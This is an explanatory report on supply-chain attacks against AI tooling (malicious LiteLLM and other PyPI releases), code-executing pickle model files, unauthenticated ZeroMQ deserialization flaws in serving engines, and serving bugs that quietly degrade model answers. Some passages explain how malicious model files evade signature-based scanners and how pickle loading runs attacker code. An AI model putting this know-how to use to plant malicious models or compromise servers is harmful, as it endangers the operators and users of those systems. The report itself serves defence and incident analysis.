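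The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). LiteLLM had 92.2 million downloads in the month to October 10, or about 2,130 a minute. At that rate, there would have been about 222,000 downloads in the 104 minutes before PyPI stopped offering the release. By PyPI's method, the malicious version's share was therefore 22%, about half the March figure. More users may have been waiting before installing new releases, but Wiz and PyPI may also have counted differently. Neither figure includes Docker images.

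Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run models at the owner's expense. By October 26, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

### Why a gateway concentrates the harm

LiteLLM's gateway keeps the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in one database, so a thief who breaks into a single server can get into every account the gateway uses. The October malware took these keys directly from the database, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on an analysis by the security firm SafeDep. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker had also focused on keys to AI providers when searching LiteLLM's own systems.

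Suppose a hospital sends its requests to one provider and keeps another as a backup, with a gateway to switch between them. Anyone who steals the gateway's database has the keys to both, even if the providers have different models, data centers and staff. The thief could use up the spending limits on both accounts in the same hour. Even if the thief does nothing, the hospital must replace both keys quickly, and a mistake could cut it off from both providers at once. The backup still helps if one provider has an outage, but does little if someone compromises the gateway.

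Besides stealing credentials, the October malware installed a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to return. Someone who controls a gateway can in principle read and change every request and answer that passes through it. If the gateway also runs the company's content filters, as LiteLLM's can, the attacker could turn them all off at once.

### PyTorch Lightning and Microsoft Agent Framework

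Attackers compromised at least two other widely used AI packages in 2026. One was PyTorch Lightning, a library that organizes the training of PyTorch models. On April 30, two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, appeared on PyPI 13 minutes apart. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) found the same malware in both, with small changes in the second apparently meant to evade detection. The malware ran when a program imported the package, stole cloud and GitHub credentials, and published infected versions of any project those credentials gave access to. The developers' advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), last updated on May 12, described the cause as still under investigation.

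The other case is Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 appeared 33 minutes apart on November 17 and ran a credential stealer every time Python started. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the exposure window at about 45 minutes and the package's usual traffic at 190,000 downloads a month. At that rate, the package was downloaded perhaps 200 times during the attack, counting all versions, compared with LiteLLM's 119,000.

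Even a few downloads can matter a great deal if they come from build machines. The malware searched for the credentials that automated jobs use on Microsoft's and GitHub's build services. Version 1.26.2 also searched for the short-lived identity tokens that GitHub issues to these jobs. Some projects publish with these tokens instead of a permanent key. One successful theft could have started another series of compromises, spreading from project to project.

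### Why compromises come in clusters

A company that uses both LiteLLM and Telnyx might treat a malicious release of each as a separate, rare event. Suppose, for illustration, that each package has one every ten years on average, or about a 1 in 520 chance in any given week. If the two were independent, both would happen in the same week about once in 520 × 520 weeks, or every 5,200 years.

In March, the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx happened three days apart. Suppose half of the attacks on LiteLLM come with an attack on Telnyx in the same week, because the attackers got both keys from one theft. The company should then expect both attacks in the same week once in 1,040 weeks, or every 20 years. The risk from each package is the same as before, but a week with both attacks is 260 times as likely.

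Attacks that come close together are also harder to respond to. A security team still replacing its keys after the LiteLLM attack on Tuesday had to deal with the Telnyx attack on Friday. If the team had missed a publishing key, attackers could have used it to compromise the team's own package.

The evidence connecting separate incidents is strong for March and weaker for the rest of the year. A likely link appears in May, when attackers released a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that incident attributes it to TeamPCP, and the malware fetched its code from the same small range of internet addresses as the Telnyx malware. LiteLLM was unaffected this time because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the package.

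The October attack on LiteLLM began with a different leak, and Martin describes the attacker as unidentified. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP. Incidents without a shared key or attacker can still be related, because other attackers can copy a method that has worked. The LiteLLM attacks in March and October and the one on Agent Framework all used code that ran whenever Python started. A shared method makes further attacks more likely in general but, unlike a stolen key, doesn't determine which package is attacked next or when.

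Nearly all the documented harm so far is theft, which usually leaves the victim's AI systems running. But TeamPCP could have made many of them fail at the same time. The March malware for LiteLLM regularly downloaded and ran whatever code the group had put on its server. Two days earlier, in the same campaign, the group was distributing a script that erased a machine's disk if its time zone and language settings were Iranian.

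How far a cascade spreads depends on R, the average number of new compromises that each compromise causes. If R is below 1 and stays the same at each step, the expected total number of compromises, including the first, is 1/(1 − R), which is two for an R of 0.5 and ten for an R of 0.9. If R is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of targets or people revoke the keys. Nobody has measured R for software packages, and it must vary widely, since the npm worm got into 28 packages from a single publisher.

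Quickly revoking stolen keys lowers R, because attackers need time to find out what each key gives them access to. LiteLLM's developers replaced the keys affected in March within three days, but the master key they exposed in May still worked 136 days later.

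## Model files and internal messages that can run code

The malicious releases of Ultralytics and LiteLLM were programs, which people expect to run when they install them. A model file can also run code, although it looks more like data because it is mostly a list of weights. A file in pickle, a common format for sharing models, can contain instructions that the computer carries out as it opens the file. Several serving engines have also used pickle for messages between their own processes, and in some setups anyone who could send such a message could run code on the server.

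### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A trained model in a computer's memory is a structure of layers, settings and arrays of weights that refer to one another. Saving the model means converting this structure into a file that another program can read back, which programmers call serialization. Python's built-in serialization format, pickle, stores the steps for rebuilding the structure rather than the finished structure.

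*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Python's small built-in interpreter, the Pickle Machine, goes through the file's instructions in order. Some instructions create a simple value, such as a number or text. Others import a function by name and call it with inputs also in the file. The results go onto a stack, and whatever is on top at the end is the loaded model.

Harmless model files also need function calls, typically to turn blocks of raw numbers back into arrays that PyTorch can use. But a pickle file can name almost any function on the machine, including those that run operating-system commands. If an attacker puts one of those in the file, the command runs during loading, before the user runs the model. Researchers have warned about this since 2011, but pickle spread anyway because it was convenient.

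### Formats that store only data

In September 2022 Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest website for sharing models, released safetensors as a safer alternative. A safetensors file contains the model's weights and labels for them, such as each array's name and shape. It cannot specify a function to call, so it contains nothing for a program to execute when reading it. The code that defines the model's layers must come from elsewhere, usually a library the user has already installed.

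GGUF, which appeared in August 2023, is a format for loading and running language models quickly. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) classes it with safetensors as a weights-only format. ONNX files also describe the model's whole calculation as a graph of operations, so that different programs can run the same model. ONNX doesn't let a file call arbitrary Python functions, but Kellas and colleagues count it among the formats whose permitted operations an attacker could abuse in specific settings. They knew of no real attack of this kind.

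These formats restrict the contents of a model file, but not the files that come with it. Some publishers include Python code with the weights, for designs that the standard libraries don't yet support, and vLLM has a setting that lets operators refuse to run this code. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, vLLM ignored the setting for two families of models, NemotronVL and KimiK25, so an operator who had refused could still run a stranger's code. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* describes the flaw as an incomplete fix of two earlier ones, because the developers had repaired other parts of vLLM but not the two files for these models.

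### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's developers could not easily abandon pickle because too many existing models used it. In version 1.13 they added a restricted loading mode called weights_only, which still reads pickle files but allows only a short list of functions needed for rebuilding weights. It stops with an error if the file calls anything else. Users had to turn the mode on themselves until version 2.6 made it the default.

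The restriction also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model would not load in the restricted mode. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month. A user who gets the error can add functions to the list or switch the mode off. Some libraries switch it off automatically, including flair, a text-analysis library with at least one model that has been downloaded more than a million times. Someone who upgrades to PyTorch 2.6 can therefore still load such models without any restriction.

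In April 2025, weights_only mode itself turned out to be unsafe in older versions of PyTorch. Ji'an Zhou had found that a malicious file could run code even with the mode switched on. According to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's own documentation had treated this setting as safe. A CVE number is the public identifier of a security flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as repaired, so the flaw never affected the new default. It most affected people who had switched the mode on in an older version as a precaution and then trusted it with files from strangers.

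The default mode had a second flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), published in January, describes how a malicious file loaded in this mode could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, but Debian, a version of Linux, distributes its own copies of PyTorch, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists those based on versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable.

Two content filters built from different models share any flaw in this mode if both rely on it.

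### How common pickle files are

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of pickle on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years. They looked at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and judged file formats by extension. At the last point, in March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file.

That figure probably overstates how often people open pickle files. Many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors, and their users may load only the safe version. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Those with only pickle had more than 400 million, which is the better guide to how often users had no choice of format. The measurement is also more than a year and a half old, though pickle downloads were still rising when it ended.

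### What the scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malicious code. Most scanners read a file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can evade these scanners by using a function that isn't on the list or by packing the file in a way the scanner can't read.

Ali and Case built ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model on an isolated machine and records what it does to files, processes and network connections. They used it on 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three websites between March 25 and May 5, 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. They then ran four other scanners on those 41 and compared all five tools on a separate collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models that Kellas and colleagues had assembled.

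| Scanner | Found among the 41 from Hugging Face | Found among the 84 in the separate collection | False alarms among 252 harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 (all, by selection) | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column is uninformative because ModelShield itself selected those 41 models. In the separate collection it missed 37 of 84, although 23 of the 37 did nothing harmful when run. One, for example, only printed a line of text. The other scanners' results also depend heavily on the sample, so no single percentage describes how good any of these scanners is. Fickling found most of the Hugging Face models but almost none in the collection, where it could not read PyTorch's archive files.

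The count of 41 is probably too low. On a subset of 10,000 models, Ali and Case checked every model that at least one of the four other scanners had flagged. Of these 565 models, 8 were malicious, and ModelShield had found only 5 of the 8. The scanners had flagged about 70 harmless models for each malicious one, which shows why people ignore warnings.

A false safety label can be worse than no label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious test models in Skops, a format that none of Hugging Face's scanners supported. The website labeled both models "Safe" because no scanner had raised an alarm.

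Scanners are also a shared component. PickleScan is part of Hugging Face's own checks, so a malicious file that it misses will pass that check for every visitor to the site. Running a second scanner helps less if it has the same weaknesses. ModelScan and PickleScan raised false alarms on the same 16 harmless models, and there are several file formats that neither can read.

The restricted mode and *PickleBall* instead list what a file is allowed to do. *PickleBall* analyzes the source code of the library that made a model to find which functions that library's models need, and blocks the rest. It stopped all 84 malicious models in the collection and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones.

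Documented attacks through model files have been small so far. Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until August 19 and found another 105 malicious models, bringing the total to 146. They describe four of these as real-world malware. One gave its author remote control of any machine that loaded it, and had 108 downloads in three days. The malicious LiteLLM releases in March had far more downloads, probably because a newly uploaded model has no users yet. An attacker who stole the publishing key for a popular pickle model could reach many more people.

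### The same weakness in messages between machines

A large model may not fit on one machine, so serving engines can split it across several, which exchange messages. Many engines send these messages with ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. This is tolerable on a private connection between trusted machines, but if the connection has no authentication, anyone who can reach it can run code on the server.

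In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security found this weakness in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. They then found nearly identical code in five other projects, and published the results in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data |
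| vLLM | May 2025: left the flaw in an old engine that was already off by default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | May 2025: began to verify messages with a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete repairs as of November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | No repair as of November 2025 |

Oligo counts vLLM as fixed because a newer engine without the flaw had replaced the old one as the default. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-30165* shows that the maintainers left the old engine unrepaired because they judged that a repair would require too many changes. They advised anyone still using it across several machines to keep it on a secure network.

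The flaws also differed in how easily an attacker could reach them. The vLLM flaw affected only installations that used the old engine to split a model over several machines, which the maintainers thought was uncommon. For TensorRT-LLM, GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) says that an attacker would need local access to the server. Experts can also disagree about how serious such a flaw is. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

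### Copied code as a coupling factor

Oligo traced some of these flaws to direct copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no such evidence for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM, whose programmers may have chosen the same convenient function independently. The function's documentation seldom warned of the danger, according to Oligo, and coding assistants such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

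Suppose a company runs one content filter on vLLM and the other on SGLang so that no single serving engine can bring down both. The two engines still shared the defect, which was in a few lines of each project's own code. An engineer comparing their dependency lists would find PyTorch and ZeroMQ on both, but not those lines. Switching one filter to TensorRT-LLM wouldn't have avoided the problem, since that engine had the same weakness.

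Copied defects also take longer to remove. The developers of a shared package can fix a defect for everyone by publishing one repaired version, but when code has been copied, each project has to find and repair its own copy. Meta replaced pickle in October 2024, seven months before NVIDIA and vLLM published their advisories, and SGLang's repairs were still incomplete 13 months after Meta's. In the meantime, anyone who read about Meta's repair had a good idea of what to look for in the other projects.

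However, systems that contain copies of the same flawed code are less likely to fail together than systems that run the same shared version. The flaw may require different settings to be reachable in vLLM and SGLang, and an attacker would have to adapt the attack to each. How much this helps the company with two filters depends mostly on its network. If both filters accept messages from the same internal network, an intruder there could try to attack both within hours.

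Some flaws do show up in a dependency list. vLLM's developers fixed one in version 0.14.1 that could let an attacker run code through a malicious video. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, the attack combined a mistake in vLLM with another in a decoder from OpenCV and FFmpeg, libraries for handling images and video. A company could search its systems for the faulty decoder by name, which it can't do for a copied passage of code.

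### Serving-engine flaws disclosed in 2026

Reports of pickle combined with unprotected ZeroMQ connections continued in 2026. In March, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described the combination in two optional parts of SGLang. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) reported it in a third part, a backup system. The developers had not found every instance, even after Oligo's report and the March repairs.

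OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes the same pattern in KTransformers, another program for running language models. The serving engine LMDeploy also had it from version 0.9.2 until the repair in 0.16.0, though Action1's *CVE-2026-76850* notes that it affected only installations that split the work of answering a request among separate servers. LMDeploy's developers replaced pickle with JSON, as Meta had done. These records don't show whether anyone copied the code from the earlier projects or several teams made the same mistake independently.

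A case from October involved LMCache, a program that stores intermediate results for vLLM and similar engines. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. The flaw affected every version from 0.3.9, released a year earlier, to 0.5.5, and no fix was available as of October 7.

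By default, LMCache's standalone server accepts connections only from its own machine, so most outsiders could not reach the flaw. But the project's example configuration for Kubernetes clusters opened the server to every network the machine was on. Operators who started from that example would all have shared both the flaw and the setting that exposed it.

Removing pickle would not eliminate all such flaws. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, is written in C and C++. In November the security company VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in its optional server for spreading a model over several machines. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the server skipped a size check on certain messages and then wrote to memory it should not have touched. This flaw also scored 9.8. The developers had released a fixed build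 two days before the disclosure.

Updating can replace one flaw with another. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists a flaw in SGLang versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 that let remote attackers run Python code. Version 0.5.10 fixed the flaws from March, so operators who installed it to get those fixes also got the new flaw.

### Vulnerabilities and known attacks

A severity score measures how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage they could do under stated conditions, but not how often the flaw has been exploited. Oligo filmed working demonstrations against TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, and found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production AI servers. These findings show that an attack was possible, but Oligo didn't report any criminal attacks that used these flaws.

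The records for 2026 are similar. Orca Security reported no publicly confirmed attacks using the video flaw in vLLM. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), which covers one of SGLang's flaws from March, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of a demonstration but not of an attack. In May, MITRE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) disclosed another unsafe use of serialization in TensorRT-LLM, for which CISA recorded no exploitation.

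However, CISA made both assessments on the day the flaw became public, so they can't reflect anything that happened later. Operators may also not notice an attack. JFrog's advisory on LMCache doesn't explain how to check whether someone has already broken into a server, so a lack of reported attacks on LMCache is only weak evidence that none have happened.

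## Serving bugs that degrade answers while the service stays up

On June 16, 2026, about one in ten requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models started to fail. The company posted a notice six minutes later, and the problem ended within two hours. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) could give the failure rate and the times to the minute because failed requests return error messages, which are easy to count.

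A serving engine can also answer every request but get some of the answers wrong. Monitoring then shows a healthy service, and a gateway that switches providers after an error doesn't switch. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from five engines, including vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. Over 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or slow answers. The real share is probably higher, because the data came from bug reports and people are more likely to report a crash than a slightly worse answer.

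### How an engine picks the next word

The forward pass ends with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The engine turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A low temperature favors the highest-scoring token more strongly, and at zero the engine picks that token.

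Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only four tokens is continuing the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees" at a sampling temperature of 1.

| Next token | Score | Probability | Probability if a bug removes the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 9 | 86.2% | 0 |
| C | 7 | 11.7% | 84.4% |
| centigrade | 5 | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| Fahrenheit | 4 | 0.6% | 4.2% |

Engines usually discard unlikely tokens before choosing one. Top-k selection keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p selection adds tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude. Here the first three tokens reach a threshold of 0.99, so the engine discards "Fahrenheit". It then draws one of the three at random, in proportion to their probabilities, which is called sampling.

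Now suppose a bug makes the engine drop "Celsius" from the candidates. The probabilities of the next two tokens add up to only 95.8%, so "Fahrenheit" remains a candidate, and the engine picks it about once in 24 tries. The other 23 times, the reader sees "100 degrees C" or "100 degrees centigrade" and notices nothing wrong.

The text stays fluent because the replacement is usually a token that the model also found plausible, and the model continues from there. Even a rare fault can therefore spoil many answers. If the engine loses the top token once in 1,000 tokens, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one replacement (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

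Faults earlier in the calculation, which make the scores themselves wrong, can look much the same to a reader. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 3 model running on vLLM. The model was asked for the cost of a food order and correctly worked out $15 for sandwiches, $3 for chips and $2 for cookies. It then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. The same model running on Hugging Face's standard library answered $29. vLLM was misusing sliding-window attention, which limits how far back in the text some of the model's layers look. The bug cut Gemma 3's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, by nearly 30%. It raised no error or warning, and the developers spent months looking in the wrong places.

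### Three bugs in Claude at once

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic attributed this to three separate bugs that had overlapped.

| Fault | Cause | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4, from August 5; main fix on September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
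| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Not given |
| Lost tokens | New token-selection code exposed a compiler bug on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, from August 25 or 26 to September 4; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Not given |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. For more than three weeks, fewer than one request in 100 was misrouted. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests over the available servers. The change sent far more ordinary requests to the wrong servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later.

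The routing was also "sticky": after one request went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. If 1,000 users each send ten messages and 0.8% are misrouted, that makes 80 bad answers. Scattered at random, they would reach about 77 people, nearly all of whom would get just one. If whole conversations are misrouted, eight people get ten bad answers each. Those eight would be sure that the model was broken, while other users would see no problem. Asking the question again in the same conversation, the obvious remedy, would seldom help. In practice, about 30% of users of the coding assistant Claude Code had at least one message misrouted.

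The corrupted output was easier to see. The wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code.

Customers can also buy access to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, neither of which had the corrupted output or the lost tokens. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, about one ninetieth of the highest rate reported for Sonnet 4. On Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004% of requests, though McAllister doesn't describe this as a peak, so the comparison is rough.

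A company using Anthropic's own service with Bedrock as a backup would therefore have had a good alternative during the worst days, even though both ran the same model. But it would have had to switch by hand, because there were no errors to trigger an automatic switch. The fix also reached Bedrock later. Anthropic corrected its routing on September 4, but FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the completed fix to September 16 on Vertex AI and September 18 on Bedrock.

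### A workaround that hid another bug

Rounding was the original cause of the lost tokens. Claude's models calculate probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. TPUs work natively with 32-bit numbers, and their compiler, XLA, converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two parts of the token-selection code could identify different tokens as the most probable.

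In a simplified example, one operation calculates the highest token probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4012. A later operation keeps only tokens that are at least that probable, but it uses a bf16 copy of the probabilities, in which 0.4012 has been rounded to 0.4004. The most probable token therefore falls below the cutoff, and the engine discards it.

In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround because the engine occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been masking a bug in a different operation, approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens. Finding them exactly is slow when a model is split across tens of chips, so the approximate version saves time by accepting mistakes among the least probable tokens. The bug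 sometimes made it drop the most probable ones.

This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. A batch is the group of requests that the engine processes together, so whether one customer got a bad answer could depend on how many other people were using the server. The result also changed with the operations that ran before and after, and with whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

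Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. They then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic gradually worked out what had happened. Its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), described two resolved bugs on September 9. The company added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12 and published a full account of three bugs on September 17, six weeks after the first one had started.

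Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations throughout, but they did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because misrouting a small share of requests barely changes the overall score. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 70% when its requests go to the wrong server. (The ten-point loss is hypothetical, since Anthropic has not published a figure.) If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. Chance alone moves the score on a test of n questions by about √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n), so the test needs a million questions for the drop to be twice that size. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 1.6 points, and 2,500 questions are enough. But the misrouted share stayed that high only briefly, and a test that doesn't run on the live servers would miss the routing error altogether.

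McAllister adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final answer won't detect it. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. The reports contradicted one another because each bug had its own symptoms and affected different models at different rates. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody connected them with that day's change to load balancing, which had seemed harmless.

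Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it now runs continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a criticism from Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who noticed that the published test for the compiler bug printed its results instead of checking them automatically, as a proper unit test would. His criticism is fair, because a check that the most probable token survives selection needs no statistics when one counterexample proves the bug. However, the check would have to run with the batch size and neighboring operations that trigger the bug, and it would not have detected the routing problem.

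Gu and colleagues' tool, EKKA, looks for bugs by comparing the calculation itself with a slower program that the user trusts. It runs the same prompts through both and compares the intermediate results at each stage of the model. Small differences are normal, because both programs round their numbers, so Gu and colleagues divide the engine's error by the amount that rounding alone explains:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ ÷ (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

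X_T is the suspect engine's output, X_R is the trusted program's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the trusted program's output at full precision. The bars measure the overall size of a difference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If R stays near 1, rounding explains the error. The bug is probably in the first component after which R becomes high and stays high.

On a benchmark of real bugs from vLLM and SGLang, the tool found the right cause on its first attempt 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30. It also diagnosed four new bugs, which the developers confirmed. But it covers only the model's code and the GPU kernels, so it can't diagnose routing errors. A bug that changes when debugging tools are on might also disappear while the tool is recording.

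### Nonsense from ChatGPT

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users strings of words that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces this to an optimization the company had introduced that day. On certain GPU configurations, the kernels produced incorrect results, and the model chose slightly wrong numbers when selecting tokens. Each number stands for a token, so a slightly wrong number can mean an unrelated word.

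According to the record, OpenAI began investigating at 11:40 p.m. and identified the problem seven minutes later. It was monitoring the service by 12:59 a.m. and declared the incident over at 7:14. The record doesn't include the number of users affected.

Claude's lost tokens also came from the token-selection step, but Anthropic took more than a week to reverse the change even on the first affected model. People can recognize gibberish without a benchmark, and a change made the same day is an obvious possible cause. A fault that makes answers slightly worse can eventually affect more people than one that produces gibberish, because it lasts longer.

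### Codex and GLM-5

Other providers have had the same trouble finding such faults. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse. A group of engineers spent a week solely proposing and testing possible causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that they found several small causes and no single large one.

One was a bug in constrained sampling, in which the engine permits only tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model was trained on, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. OpenAI believes the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The engineers also noticed slightly worse results on some older hardware, which they removed. They had trained a statistical model to predict whether users came back, using details such as the hardware and software version, and its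 results gave some support to this observation.

*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, a developer outside OpenAI, attributes a regression in Codex version 0.43.0 to a security measure that ran whenever the program started. The version was released on October 1, 2025, and johnzfitch reported the cause 99 days later, on January 8, 2026. OpenAI's engineers had missed the problem, although they had run evaluations on every version from 0.40 onward, including 0.43.0.

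In 2026, users complained that GLM-5 models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) gave garbled and repetitive answers during coding tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarizes the company's account, in which parts of the serving engine reused memory too early under heavy traffic. Engineers reproduced the problem only when they imitated the live system and increased the load, and it then appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. The company puts the rate before the repair at just over 1 in 100,000, about a thirtieth of the rate in the load test, perhaps because the live servers were seldom so busy. At hundreds of millions of calls a day, that would still mean thousands of bad answers daily.

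Zhipu's engineers found that they could detect faulty answers by monitoring speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. The main model rejects nearly every guess when its stored intermediate results are corrupt, and accepts nearly every guess when it is stuck in a loop, because the next words are easy to predict. The company now stops an answer when the acceptance rate is too low or too high. This catches garbled text without anyone reading it, but it probably wouldn't catch a subtle error such as "Fahrenheit" for "Celsius".

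### The layer decides who shares the fault

In March and April 2026 users again complained that Claude had become worse, and Anthropic again found three separate causes, this time all in the application layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says they affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Customers who sent requests directly to Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' programs, were not affected, even though they were using the same models.

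On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed the decision on April 7 after users said they preferred better answers. On April 16 the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which it removed four days later after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop for two models. Both changes worked as intended, but their side effects were worse than expected.

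The March 26 change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the program deleted it again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of this record, so users saw it forget things and make odd choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

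Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it from Anthropic's own staff. Employees' daily use of a product gives good early warning of problems only if they use the same version as customers. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the exact version of Claude Code that customers get. OpenAI had already moved all its employees to the customers' Codex setup the previous October.

The Claude Code faults reached everyone who used one company's application. Faults in other layers have reached quite different groups.

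| Layer | Example | Who shared the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Users of Claude Code and two related products, but not direct API customers |
| Gateway | LiteLLM 1.91.0 and 1.91.1, July 2026 | Operators who used either version to run Claude Code through one of Bedrock's interfaces |
| Request routing | Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, August 2025 | Mainly customers of Anthropic's own service |
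| Compiler | Lost tokens, August 2025 | Customers of Anthropic's own service whose requests ran on TPUs |
| Open-source serving engine | Gemma 3 on vLLM | Any operator running that model on an affected version |

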